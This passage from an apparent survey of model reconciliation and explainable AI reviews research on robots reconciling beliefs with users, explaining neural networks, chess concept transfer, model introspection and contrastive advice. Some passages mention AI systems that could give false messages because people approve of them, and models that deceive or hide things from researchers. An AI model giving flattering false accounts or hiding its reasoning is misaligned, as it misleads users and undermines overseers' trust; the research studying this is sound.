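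distance between what the person expects the robot to do and what it will do + distance between what the robot expects the person to do and what they will do.

The two sides have reconciled their models once both distances are below a set threshold. The distances measure agreement, not accuracy. If both sides wrongly believe that a guest eats meat, they can predict each other perfectly and still serve the wrong dinner.

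Moorman and colleagues propose an experiment but do not report running one. Participants and the robot would each start with correct but incomplete facts, and the researchers would treat the combined facts as the truth. The study could show whether people and robots can pool what they know. It would not test the harder case in which the robot has recorded the microwave as open, the user says it is closed, and one has to accept the other's version.

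Neither the robot nor the user should win such disputes automatically. The robot could consider when each of them last observed the fact and how bad a mistake would be. It could reasonably take the word of a user who is looking at the microwave, but it should check the fact first when the user is in another room or when acting on a false belief could spill hot coffee.

### Dialogue without a model of the person

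When a person objects to a whole plan, a single question may not reveal enough. Dung and Son (2022), in *On Model Reconciliation*, let the robot learn about the person's model over several rounds. The robot begins by stating its plan with no explanation, and the person can reply in four ways:

- accept that no other plan is better;
- point out that they already knew part of the explanation;
- object that the plan won't work, and say which condition fails at which step;
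- propose a shorter plan.

If the person proposes a shorter plan, the robot tests it in its own model, finds out why it fails and looks for corrections that would rule it out, trying smaller sets first. In the paper's example, block a sits on block b, and the goal is to get b on top of a. The robot plans to lift a off b, put a down, pick up b and put it on a. The conversation then goes as follows:

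1. The person proposes simply putting b on a. They don't know that the robot has to be holding b first.
2. The robot explains this.
3. The person proposes picking up b and putting it on a. They don't know that the robot can't pick up a block with another on top of it.
4. The robot explains this too, and the person accepts its plan.

Each plan the person proposes is a foil that exposes one gap in their knowledge, so the robot never needs a complete model of their beliefs. In Sarwar's similar method for the warehouse robot, the person proposes plans and the agent refutes them until none is left. Both methods change only the person's model.

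Dung and Son tested their method on the same twelve planning problems as the 2017 experiments, changing the person's model in six ways. The method needed one to seven rounds and reached the same explanations as programs that already had the person's model. Longer explanations did not always take more rounds. One explanation had 41 corrections, because the person's model lacked whole actions, but took only three rounds.

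This is good evidence that an agent can do without an estimate of the person's model if the person answers well. In the tests, a second program played the person and was always truthful and exact. A real user might say only "that won't work", without identifying the condition that fails at step seven. The method was also slower than most of the methods it was compared with, because both sides have to keep solving planning problems. One conversation took more than an hour.

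The person can also argue with the agent instead of proposing plans. In *Dialectical Reconciliation via Structured Argumentative Dialogues* (Vasileiou, Kumar and colleagues, 2023), the person starts by asking about a decision, and the agent gives a supporting argument from its own model. The person can then question any part of the argument or offer a counterargument, and the agent can do the same. For example, if a household robot says it is offline, the person might object that the app shows it as connected, and the robot could answer that the app is out of date. The conversation ends when the person has no more questions or objections and signals that they understand.

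The person can understand the agent without agreeing with it, because the conversation aims to correct only the model that the person attributes to the agent. The agent's own model doesn't change. In the paper's worked example, the agent acknowledges the person's objection but doesn't answer it. So the person can dispute the agent's beliefs but can't correct them the way the wheelchair user can.

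Vasileiou and colleagues prove that every such conversation ends and succeeds, but their proof of success assumes that the person takes in whatever the agent has said, if necessary all of it. In 62 of 64 simulated settings, argument brought the person's model closer to the agent's than a single explanation did. But the longest conversations averaged 556 moves, far more than most people would sit through.

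The researchers also ran a study in which 97 people tried to work out why a household robot was offline. One group received a single explanation, and the other could choose up to four follow-up questions. On a test with four multiple-choice questions, the average scores were:

| Group | People | Score out of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Single explanation | 49 | 0.30 |
| Dialogue, all participants | 48 | 2.60 |
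| Dialogue, asked one question | 11 | 1.18 |
| Dialogue, asked more than one | 37 | 3.02 |

The difference is large, but it doesn't show that arguing itself helped. People who asked questions received more information about the faults they were tested on. Each test question had four possible answers, so guessing would have scored 1 on average. A score of 0.30 suggests that the scenario led people who heard only one explanation towards particular wrong answers. Participants also chose how many questions to ask, so those who asked more may have been more interested. The study does show that a single explanation can leave people badly confused, and that most people will ask further questions if asking is easy.

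### Mismatches that nobody asks about

The conversation about the blocks ends in agreement, but the person still doesn't know that the robot can lift one block off another only if the first block is resting on the second. The robot can't detect this gap, because not knowing the rule doesn't make any other plan look shorter than the robot's.

Dung and Son show how a later task could reveal the mismatch. Three blocks form a tower, with a on b and b on c, and the goal is to get c on top of b. The person proposes a plan that starts by lifting a off c, although a is resting on b. The robot can now identify the person's misunderstanding. A method that relies on questions and objections will not find a mismatch until it matters for some task.

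Sometimes nobody asks because both sides think they already agree. Li, Gatt and Poesio (2025), in *Grounded Misunderstandings in Asymmetric Dialogue*, studied 128 conversations in which one person described a route to another whose map was slightly different. Neither could see the other's map. GPT-5 labelled about 13,000 mentions of landmarks according to what each person seemed to have in mind. The two people were unknowingly thinking of different landmarks in 1.8% of cases. The rate depended on how the maps differed:

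- 0.2% if the landmark was identical on both maps;
- 3.2% if it was missing from one map;
- 12.0% if it appeared twice on the map of the person giving directions and once on the other.

In one conversation, the person giving directions mentioned a meadow, meaning the lower of two on their map. The other person's map showed only the upper one. When the second person asked, "a vast meadow?", the first said yes, so the question did not expose the misunderstanding. The two settled on the same meadow only when the second person described what was near it.

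These rates are approximate. When the researchers checked 504 of the labels, 5.6% contained at least one error, which is more than the overall rate of misunderstanding. In one conversation, the person giving directions mistook the end of the route for the start, and GPT-5 missed the misunderstanding even though it lasted for nearly half of the conversation. The researchers think this was partly because GPT-5 had both maps and so overestimated how much each person knew.

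Duplicates could cause the same problem for the wheelchair robot, which can't yet handle several objects of the same type. If the kitchen has two green mugs and the robot has located only one, a user who asks about the other may hear that the robot can grasp it. The user could notice the mistake more easily if the robot described where the mug it had located was.

An agent could also listen for mismatches without waiting for a question. Kowalyshyn and Scheutz (2025), in *LLMs and their Limited Theory of Mind*, tested this on six recorded conversations between a person searching a building and a remote director with an incomplete map. Three language models, including o3-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, read the transcripts and recorded each person's beliefs, goals and commitments after every utterance. The researchers compared these records with ones made by people who had also watched video of the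 search. The models did well on straightforward passages but made systematic errors when reasoning about space or interpreting hesitations and false starts. Stronger models were available even then, and newer ones may do better. But some of what the searcher saw never came up in the conversation, so no model could recover it from a transcript.

People don't always ask questions, and when they don't, the agent has to go back to estimating their model. *Towards the Role of Theory of Mind in Explanation* points out that an explainer with wrong or incomplete beliefs about the listener may not realise that there is anything to explain. Waiting for questions therefore works best when the person is likely to notice a mismatch before it does any harm, as when the robot doesn't offer to grasp a cup. A user who assumes that the robot can tell a full thermos from an empty one has no reason to ask about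 it until the coffee spills, so the robot has to bring it up first.

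## Explaining a learned system that has no readable model

The wheelchair robot can explain why it can't pick up a cup because its engineers gave it a database of the objects it has located. A neural network trained for the same job would have no such database. It would turn camera images into movements using millions of numerical weights, none labelled "cup" or "grasping requires an empty gripper". *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that older rule-based programs such as the medical system MYCIN could display the rule they had applied, but a modern language model has no such rule. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) adds that even someone who knew everything about a language model's architecture and training data might be unable to predict how it will respond.

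This affects every step of model reconciliation:

| Step | With a planning model | With a neural network |
|---|---|---|
| List the agent's facts and rules | Read them from the model | There is no list to read |
| Find the mismatches | Compare the list with the estimate of the person's model | There is nothing on the agent's side to compare |
| Check that a correction is enough | Add it to the person's model and test the plan again | There is no rule to add |
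| State the correction | Turn the rule into a sentence | People may have no word for what the network relies on |

*Bridging the Gap* (Sreedharan, Soni and colleagues, 2020) calls the last problem a vocabulary mismatch. It can also arise when a person's word is too broad. *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that human concepts may merge situations that differ for the system. For example, a hospital porter may think of corridors as either clear or blocked, while a delivery robot has learned to avoid clear corridors with polished floors because its wheels slip. It would be true to tell the porter that such a corridor is clear, but that wouldn't explain why the robot avoids it.

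Researchers can usually still simulate an alternative course of action to see what happens, and ask people which actions puzzle them.

### Learning from people's reactions

*Model-Free Model Reconciliation* (Sreedharan, Olmo and colleagues, 2019) replaces the model of the person with a program that learns to predict whether people will find an action puzzling after hearing certain facts.

In their example, a warehouse robot carries boxes from racks to a chute. It visits Station 1 when its battery is low or when it is carrying a fragile box, which needs an inspection there. A new employee sees the robot make this detour with a full battery. Telling the employee that the robot recharges at the station wouldn't help, even though it is true and concerns the detour.

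Each training example contains one step of the robot's behaviour, the messages a person had seen beforehand, and the person's verdict on whether the step made sense. Once the program has learned to predict these verdicts, it chooses the set of messages with the lowest total of

cost of the messages + α × (number of steps it expects to puzzle the person).

Suppose each message carries a penalty of 1, and one message would explain the detour. If α is 3, the penalty for saying nothing is 3, so the robot explains. If α is 0.5, the penalty for saying nothing is only 0.5, so the robot stays silent and leaves the employee puzzled.

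The researchers first tested this on simulated people in three small grid worlds. They created each simulated person by changing three settings in the robot's model, such as the location of a station or the chance of slipping. A decision tree, which predicts by applying a series of simple tests, learned the verdicts easily.

They then showed 45 people the warehouse robot carrying a fragile box with a full battery. The participants watched eight runs, with a new message after each of the first seven. The researchers excluded seven people who had found nothing puzzling in the first run. For the other 38, the decision tree was 93.5% accurate on data held back from training. Most steps in a run are ordinary moves, so a program that always predicted that a step made sense could also score well, but the paper doesn't report how accurate it would be. The participants had also all learned the same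 basic facts beforehand. Real employees would vary more, and the researchers suggest sorting them into groups with a separate predictor for each.

The tree predicted that one message, "fragile boxes need to be inspected at station #1", would be enough. People could infer from it that the box was fragile. The minimally complete explanation was longer because it also stated that the box was fragile. Learning from people's reactions can therefore produce a shorter explanation than an exact search, which doesn't account for such inferences.

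The method learns what stops people from being puzzled rather than comparing two models, so it may leave their false beliefs in place. Sreedharan and colleagues also warn that nothing in the method requires the messages to be true, so a system that learned only from people's approval could end up giving false messages that people approve of. In their experiments the messages came from the robot's own model, which was readable. For a neural network, someone would first have to find true statements about the system to use as messages.

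### Building a partial model in the person's words

*Bridging the Gap* offers a way to find such statements. The agent's model can take any form, as long as a program can use it to simulate what an action would do in a given situation. The person provides a list of concepts that seem relevant, such as "on a ladder" or "next to a skull". For each concept, the researchers train a classifier to recognise it in the agent's internal description of a situation, using examples with and without the concept.

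The person also provides a foil. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, the agent plans to jump over a skull and collect a key, and the person asks why it doesn't just walk left. The program simulates this and finds that the move fails, because the skull is in the way. It then looks for the reason:

1. It lists every concept that was absent when the move failed. The list includes negative concepts, such as "no skull on the left".
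2. It takes random walks from points along the two routes to find nearby situations in which moving left succeeds.
3. Whenever the move succeeds without one of the listed concepts, it crosses that concept off, since the move can't require it.
4. It reports a concept that remains. Here, moving left requires that there is no skull on the left.
5. If no concept remains, it reports that the vocabulary is inadequate.

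Sometimes the foil works but costs more than the agent's plan. The program then looks for a small set of concepts that shows why, using the lowest cost it has seen for an action when those concepts are present. If the person suggests attacking the skull, the program might report that attacking with a skull on the left costs at least 500, while the agent's whole plan costs 20.

These answers depend on a limited number of samples and on classifiers that make mistakes, so the program also calculates how confident it should be. If an action requires a concept, the concept should be present every time the action succeeds. If not, the concept should be present about as often as it is in general. With a perfect classifier, each success with the concept present therefore multiplies the odds that it is a requirement by

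1 ÷ (the share of all situations in which the concept is present).

From even odds, five successes raise the probability to about 97% for a concept present in half of all situations, but only to about 51% for one present in 99% of them. When the classifier is imperfect, a success without the concept lowers the probability but doesn't rule the concept out. The program drops a concept when its probability falls below a threshold (1% in the tests).

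The program found the correct requirement or cost in every test on Montezuma's Revenge and versions of Sokoban, a box-pushing game. It gave one correct answer a probability of only 0.511 because the concept was so common, but it had already eliminated every other answer. The researchers had chosen the concepts for Montezuma's Revenge themselves, which made success more likely. For Sokoban they used concepts suggested by students who had tried the game.

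Sreedharan and colleagues also tested the explanations on people. Nineteen out of 20 preferred hearing the missing requirement to hearing only which action had failed, and 16 out of 20 preferred hearing why an alternative had a high cost to seeing a list of costs. In another test, participants had to work out that they needed to turn on a switch before pushing a box. The 23 who received the missing requirement finished in an average of 44 seconds. The 25 who saw saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the screen an AI agent would focus on, took an average of 134 seconds. The highlighted area always included the switch, but the maps didn't show that it had to be turned on. This shows that stating a requirement in words helps, but a hint written by a person might have worked just as well.

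The researchers describe their method as a special case of model reconciliation in which the person's model is empty. The program treats anyone who suggests a bad alternative as lacking some information, so it may tell them a requirement they already know. The program explains why the alternative fails, not how the network chose its plan. Its explanation would be the same for a network that jumped whenever a certain pattern of pixels appeared as for one that had learned about skulls.

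When the vocabulary is inadequate, the agent can ask for help. Sreedharan and colleagues suggest showing the person one situation in which the action fails and another in which it succeeds, and asking what is present only in the second. This works if the person knows the concept but forgot to list it. They knew of no general method for teaching a concept that the person lacks. The program may also fail to detect that a concept is missing. For example, if a bridge is always lit when it is safe to cross, the program could report that crossing requires light.

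### Chess concepts taught to grandmasters

*Symbols as a Lingua Franca for Bridging Human-AI Chasm* (2021) uses the term "vocabulary reconciliation" for making sure that an agent and a person share enough concepts to communicate. It warns that human vocabulary may not be enough to explain a superhuman system. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people could learn concepts from AlphaZero, a program that became stronger than any human at chess by playing against itself. AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations.

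The researchers assumed that each concept corresponds to a direction in the network's internal activity. To find one, they compared a line of play that AlphaZero chose with lines it had considered and rejected. They looked for a direction v, involving as few of the network's units as possible, for which

v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at every step, where z⁺ is the network's activity on the chosen line and z⁻ its activity on a rejected line. The concept is then at least as strong throughout the line AlphaZero prefers. For concepts that AlphaZero tries to avoid, they reversed the inequality.

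Most of the directions they found were not useful or not new, so they applied two filters:

- **Teachability.** They trained an earlier version of AlphaZero, which rarely found the right moves, on positions that illustrated the concept, and checked whether it improved on new ones. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.
- **Novelty.** They checked whether they could reconstruct the direction more accurately from AlphaZero's games than from human games. This removed 27.1% of the rest.

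The second filter comes close to comparing two models, but the researchers ran both sets of games through AlphaZero's network. This compared how AlphaZero represents its own games and human games, not what AlphaZero and grandmasters know. An idea that grandmasters understand but rarely get to play could therefore look new.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part in the study. Each solved four puzzles on each of three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles on the same concepts. The researchers didn't name or describe the concepts.

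| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after | Gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | 9 |

The paper gives the last gain as 6 points, which would be right if the fourth player had solved 7 of 16. In total, the grandmasters solved 13 of 52 puzzles before and 24 of 51 after. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two.

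In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop directly to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke Black into advancing a pawn, then moved the bishop to the same square. The pawn's advance weakened the black king's defences, so White could later give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still have the better position. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles on that concept before studying the solutions and two of four afterwards.

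*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), a longer early version of the study, also describes a concept that the training didn't successfully teach. The concept was to value space and active pieces over material. A grandmaster who had found the right move in one puzzle before the training chose the wrong move after it. Grandmasters also sometimes mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments but played a different one. They may have understood the idea but not trusted it enough to act on it.

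The gains may not all come from learning particular concepts. AI students that trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games improved much less than those that trained on positions illustrating a concept. The study made no such comparison for the grandmasters, who may simply have learned to expect strange moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, although they think it is less likely with top players. They call the study a proof of concept.

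The study also avoided the vocabulary problem by teaching the grandmasters through examples. The researchers admit that their own descriptions may not fully capture the concepts. Learning from examples is reasonable for experts with hours to study a few positions, but a rescue commander needs an explanation in one sentence.

Getting that sentence from a language model is difficult even in chess. Press and Golubev (2026), in *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, score an explanation by whether the idea it describes carries over to new positions. The best language models did surprisingly poorly, often describing superficial features of the board. Their average score nearly tripled when they used a method that looks for properties present after one move but not after another. One example compares a move Viswanathan Anand played against Magnus Carlsen with the move a chess engine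 preferred. Anand's move is the foil, so the explanation concerns a real disagreement, but the method compares the two moves, not the beliefs behind them. The score also doesn't show whether the engine relied on the idea or whether a player could learn it.

### New words for a model's concepts

In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue that people need new words for machine concepts. They assume that people and machines divide up the world differently. For example, researchers found a unit in a network that tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and called it a "sentiment neuron". The familiar name can lead people to assume that the unit matches the human idea of sentiment, whereas a new name would remind them to check. New words are also easy to combine. Someone without the word "house" could describe a house each time, but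 would find it hard to come up with "houseboat".

One objection is that the gap may close as models improve. Hewitt and colleagues reply that it is likely to widen once machines surpass people, and that a meaningless change to a prompt can still drastically alter a model's answer for reasons nobody understands. This sensitivity to prompts shows that models can behave strangely, but it doesn't show that the behaviour reflects a stable concept that a new word could name.

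Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, added new words to Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small language model. They left the rest of the model unchanged and adjusted only the numbers representing the new word, until asking for an answer of that kind produced, for example, a single sentence. They then asked the model what the word meant. To check its description, they put the description into the prompt in place of the word and measured how much of the gap it closed between the model's usual behaviour and the behaviour in the training examples. The averages for seven concepts were:

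| What the prompt contained | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|
| The new word | 92% |
| The model's long description | 83% |
| The best of its synonyms | 39% |
| Its first synonym | 25% |

The long descriptions were usually good, but for answers that overused the word "like", the model's description closed only 32% of the gap, while the new word closed all of it.

The model also gave "lack" as a synonym for the word that produced single-sentence answers. Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" cut its average response from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, even though the synonym had seemed like a mistake. The same request cut the median response of a different model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 37 sentences to 4. A description can therefore have the right effect on a model without making sense to a person, so someone would still have to check whether people understand the descriptions that pass this test.

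The researchers chose most of the concepts themselves, including flattery, refusals and wrong answers, so the experiment mainly shows that a model can learn and describe something people already understand. It doesn't compare the model's concepts with any particular person's.

### A language model that helps the user understand it

*Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a language model work out what a user knows and misunderstands, and use this over several exchanges to help the user understand the model. For example, a chess tutor might notice that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with slower positional play, and set puzzles on a new concept just beyond the player's current ability.

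This is the closest of these approaches to model reconciliation, because the explainer adapts to an estimate of the listener. But the article offers only hypothetical examples and no experiment. The estimate may be poor, since language models had trouble predicting what people were thinking even in a simple map task. The model also has no list of its own beliefs to compare with the estimate. Kim and colleagues concede that "Models do not know why they behave as they do". They suggest that the user could invent test cases and work with the model to find the reasons from its answers. Researchers could then measure success by whether the user can predict the model's behavior in new cases.

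The approach also depends on the model's cooperation. Kim and colleagues say it may not suit models that deceive people, and that methods that inspect a model's internals may be better for high-stakes safety work. They propose combining the two approaches by questioning a model while researchers alter its internal activity. A model that was hiding something would then have to give an account consistent with the changes the researchers had made.

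### Can a model's account of itself be trusted?

A language model can always produce an explanation of its behaviour, but the explanation may be a plausible guess. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) cites studies in which models' explanations systematically failed to describe what had determined their decisions. Asking a model about itself would have a clear advantage if the privileged access hypothesis is true. According to this hypothesis, a suitably prompted model can use information about its internal workings that an observer couldn't reliably infer from its behaviour.

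*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that a model's own explanation of an answer was more helpful for predicting its answers to related questions than an explanation that a different model had written for the same answer. This was true in all five families of models tested, even when the other model was stronger.

This doesn't necessarily mean that models observe their own reasoning. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) cites a study of judgements about language in which the advantage came largely from similarity between models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* reports that models were no better at predicting their own sampling temperature, which controls how random their answers are, than other models' temperature. Some researchers have trained models to describe internal activity and found that they describe their own better than that of other models. *Can LLMs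 Introspect?* (2026) argues that this follows from the architecture, because a model already works with its own internal representations and would have to translate another model's.

*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) sets a stricter standard. A report counts as introspective only if it is accurate, changes when the internal state changes, doesn't rely on the model reading its own earlier output, and comes from a representation of the state itself. The researchers altered a model's internal activity without changing its input text, and examined only the first piece of its reply. The alterations affected the model's reports, so in this task at least, the reports depended on its internal activity.

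Training can make self-explanations more reliable. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) found that training models on example explanations made their own explanations more faithful in most settings, while training them only to give correct answers made little difference. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) found that such explanations could also track changes in a model's behaviour. Although the training examples stayed the same, the models' explanations matched their current behaviour better than the behaviour described in those examples.

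Even an explanation that contains useful information may not help people. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 people predicted GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions, first without its explanations and then with them. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. A user who becomes much more confident but barely more accurate may be worse off than one who got no explanation. However, GPT-4 is an old model, and newer ones may explain themselves better.

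Researchers can also check a model's account against its internal activity, using methods such as the one Fraser-Taliente and colleagues developed for translating that activity into text. But as *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* notes, the translations can contain false claims and vary with which layer of the network researchers examine, so agreement between the account and a translation is useful evidence that the account is accurate but doesn't prove it.

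Users can't look inside the model, but they can often test its explanations. Suppose a coding agent says it left a file alone because the project's instructions mark the file as read-only. The user can remove that instruction from a copy of the project and run the agent several times. If it still leaves the file alone, the explanation was wrong or incomplete. If it now edits the file, the instruction mattered, but the agent may have had other reasons it didn't mention.

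## Explaining against the choice a person was likely to make

Many AI systems only give advice and leave the decision to a person. Such a system can predict the choice the person would have made alone, treat that choice as the foil, and explain why its own recommendation is better. It doesn't need to estimate everything the person believes.

In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2025) imagine a clinician who has Medication B in mind when the AI recommends Medication A. A one-sided explanation lists the reasons for A, including advantages that B shares. A contrastive explanation compares B's shorter course of treatment with A's lower risk of interacting with the patient's other drugs. The system could ask for the clinician's choice first, but earlier studies found that people dislike receiving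 advice after they have decided.

### Four modules

Buçinca and colleagues tested the idea on a task that needs no medical training. People read about a fictional character and choose the best of seven exercises for them. The system has four parts:

1. The task model scores each exercise and recommends the one with the highest score. An expert in human movement provided 322 comparisons between pairs of exercises, from which the researchers learned how much weight to give each consideration.
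2. The human model uses the same scoring function with different weights, learned from the choices of people without special training. It supplies the foil.
3. The contrast module compares the recommendation with the foil and keeps only the dimensions on which they differ.
4. A language model, GPT-4, puts those differences into words and adds everyday knowledge, such as that running is good for losing weight.

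The human model was trained on just 100 choices by 20 people. On choices it had not seen, it was right 69% of the time about which of two exercises a person would prefer. For 60% of new characters, its first choice matched the expert's. In those cases the system used the model's second choice as the foil, because a foil has to differ from the recommendation. The foil is therefore the mistake people are most likely to make, even if they are more likely to choose correctly.

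### Pilates or resistance training?

Natalie is 62, retired and not very active. She wants to build muscle and become more flexible, and she likes indoor and group activities. The AI recommends pilates, and the human model's foil is resistance training.

The score of an exercise y for a character x is

f(x, y) = w₁g₁(x, y) + w₂g₂(x, y) + … + w₇g₇(x, y).

Each g measures how well the exercise suits the character in one respect, and each w is the weight of that respect:

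- Two intensity scores penalise an exercise for being harder or easier than the character can manage. Each is zero if there is nothing to penalise.
- Three goal scores cover cardiovascular fitness, muscle and flexibility. A score is 0 if the character doesn't have that goal and 1 if the exercise matches it exactly. Otherwise it is the exercise's value minus the character's, which is negative when the exercise falls short.
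- Two preference scores are 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.

The weights and scores below are illustrative:

| Dimension | Weight | Pilates | Resistance training | Weighted difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too hard | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Too easy | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Cardiovascular fitness | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Muscle | 2 | −0.5 | 1 | −3 |
| Flexibility | 2 | 1 | −1 | +4 |
| Indoors | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
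| In a group | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Total score | | 2 | 1 | +1 |

Five of the seven dimensions are left out because the two exercises do equally well on them. GPT-4 receives only the other two, and explains that resistance training may be better for building muscle but pilates does more for flexibility. In the study's one-sided explanation, participants also read that pilates suited Natalie's fitness and her liking for indoor and group activities. That gave them no reason to prefer pilates if resistance training suited her equally well in those ways.

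Now suppose the human model gives muscle a weight of 3 instead of 2. Pilates then scores 1.5 and resistance training scores 2, so the human model selects resistance training. The disagreement comes entirely from the weight on muscle, but the contrast module compares the two exercises using only the expert's weights, so it doesn't identify that source. Someone who overrates muscle-building may already know that pilates is better for flexibility, and would learn more from hearing that the two goals matter equally for Natalie. To explain that, the system would have to compare the expert's weights with the human model's, which is closer to model reconciliation.

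The human model also can't represent a false belief about an exercise. It uses the same g scores as the expert's model, so if people think pilates is just stretching, that belief can show up only as a distorted weight.

### The experiment

Buçinca and colleagues recruited 800 adults in the United States and analysed results from 628, after excluding people who answered too quickly, took very long or seemed not to understand the task. Each participant made five decisions alone, 14 under one of five conditions, and five more alone. The conditions were:

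- no AI;
- a recommendation with a one-sided explanation;
- a predicted foil, which the system presented as what "many people" would choose;
- a random foil, presented in the same words but picked at random from the other six exercises;
- an entered foil, where participants chose first and the AI then compared its recommendation with their choice.

The researchers simulated the AI so that they could control its mistakes. It was right in 10 of the 14 decisions. They measured learning by the share of correct answers in the last five decisions, adjusted for how well people had done in the first five:

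| Condition | Later unaided decisions correct | Wrong recommendations followed |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 32% | – |
| One-sided explanation | 39% | 58% |
| Random foil | 41% | 54% |
| Entered foil | 43% | 59% |
| Predicted foil | 47% | 58% |

People who had seen predicted foils learned more than those who had seen one-sided explanations. The difference was 0.35 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.11 to 0.60, p = 0.02 after correction for multiple comparisons), or 0.4 more correct answers out of five. Compared with no AI, predicted foils had an effect of 0.65 standard deviations (p = 0.00004), while one-sided explanations had an effect of 0.30, which was not significant after correction.

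The extra learning did not detectably reduce participants' accuracy while the AI was helping. They were right 56% of the time with predicted foils and 58% with one-sided explanations, which is not a significant difference. But predicted foils didn't protect people from bad advice. The study's design made that protection hard to achieve, because whenever the AI was wrong, it recommended the human model's most likely mistake and used the next most likely one as the foil. Participants were therefore comparing two wrong answers, and the AI recommended the one they were already inclined to choose.

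The benefit also varied with people's scores on a test of willingness to consider opposing views. Among high scorers, later accuracy was 52% with predicted foils and 40% with one-sided explanations. Among low scorers, it was 42% and 38%.

### Does the foil have to be the right one?

The case for modelling the person depends on predicted foils working better than random ones. Later accuracy was 47% with predicted foils and 41% with random foils, an effect of 0.26 that was not significant at the usual 0.05 level (p = 0.09 after correction). Part of the benefit may therefore come from seeing any alternative.

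The averages suggest that this part is small, but the differences are too uncertain to say confidently how much each part contributes to the benefit. Random foils did 2 percentage points better than one-sided explanations, and predicted foils did a further 6 points better. Although random foils did significantly better than no AI, and one-sided explanations did not, this doesn't show that random foils beat one-sided explanations.

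Buçinca and colleagues think their task understated the value of a good foil, because even a random exercise meets some of a character's needs. A random exercise would also match the predicted foil about one time in six. A random medical treatment would often be absurd, and a doctor would learn little from hearing why it was worse. Random foils may also have had an advantage in this study that they would lack in medicine, because the final questions covered the same seven exercises and random foils probably introduced people to more of them.

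Simply showing participants an alternative also seems to have affected their choices. When they rejected the AI's recommendation, they were more likely to pick the foil if they had seen it, and they picked it at similar rates whether it was predicted or random.

The entered foils were exactly what each participant had chosen, so they should have worked best if accuracy were all that mattered. But they did not lead to significantly more learning than one-sided explanations, or significantly less than predicted foils. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of accuracy, because the explanation also came later. And if the participant already agreed with the AI, there was nothing to contrast, so the system gave a one-sided explanation instead.

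People who entered their own foils felt less competent, less free to choose and less connected with the AI than those who saw predicted ones. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that people may not like an AI that criticises every decision they make. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026), which studies programs that act on explicit beliefs, desires and intentions, nevertheless recommends letting users name the foil, so that it matches what they expected. Naming a foil is easier to accept when the user has chosen to ask "why not the other one?" than when the system requires an answer before it will help.

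### From an average person to a particular one

The study used one human model for all participants, although the people who supplied its training data often disagreed. For some characters, most of them chose the same exercise, but for others their choices varied widely. Buçinca and colleagues propose building a model of each user from that user's past decisions.

Munduku and Negre (2026), in *Learning from How Users Interpret*, tested a different kind of personalisation with 122 people. A program recorded which kinds of information each person emphasised, and which they mentioned together, when writing about four situations. It then used this profile to order the six sentences of a new explanation, without changing their wording. People answered 86.5% of comprehension questions correctly when the order followed their own profile, 66.0% when it followed another person's, and 63.9% when it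 followed the average profile. If an average were also no better than another person's profile for choosing foils, a single human model would lose much of the potential benefit, but the order in which someone likes to read facts may have little to do with the mistakes they make.

*Fix the Mind, Not the Move* (Hiranaka, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to personalised foils with a system that infers a person's misconceptions from their behaviour and corrects only those. The system learned from examples that each had one misconception, but it could also separate several that overlapped. In a user study, it corrected 90% of participants' misconceptions. It is closer to model reconciliation than the exercise system is, because it identifies the false belief behind a choice.

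Even a good prediction of what someone would have chosen may not be the right alternative to explain against. In *Why Someone Asked 'Why'* (Besch and Gerstenberg, 2026), about 200 people read short scenes, such as one where Sally opens a window. One group judged which alternative someone had in mind when asking why she did it. Other groups judged what was likely to happen next, what was most similar to the event, or what could have happened instead. Judgments of what could have happened instead matched the first group's answers best, with a correlation of 0.82, versus 0.58 for what was likely to happen next.

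Learning what happened seems to change which alternatives people consider. Someone who would have chosen resistance training for Natalie might start to wonder about swimming after seeing pilates recommended. The exercise system would not capture this, because its human model learned only from choices people made without seeing a recommendation. However, Besch and Gerstenberg studied how people interpret someone else's question about an everyday action, so this has yet to be tested with advice.

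An attempt to extend the method to tutoring gave unclear results. Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides (2026), in *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, assigned 85 students and recent graduates to one of four chatbots. One challenged them with counterarguments and foils, which a language model generated without data on what these users tended to get wrong. On a logic puzzle, its users showed better understanding than users of an ordinary chatbot, with an effect of 0.74, but the difference was not significant after correction (p = 0.08). Guided hints had an effect of 1.14 (p = 0.002). With about 21 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a real benefit. Many participants also hardly used the contrastive quizzes, answering fewer than one of the roughly 2.5 they saw per task.

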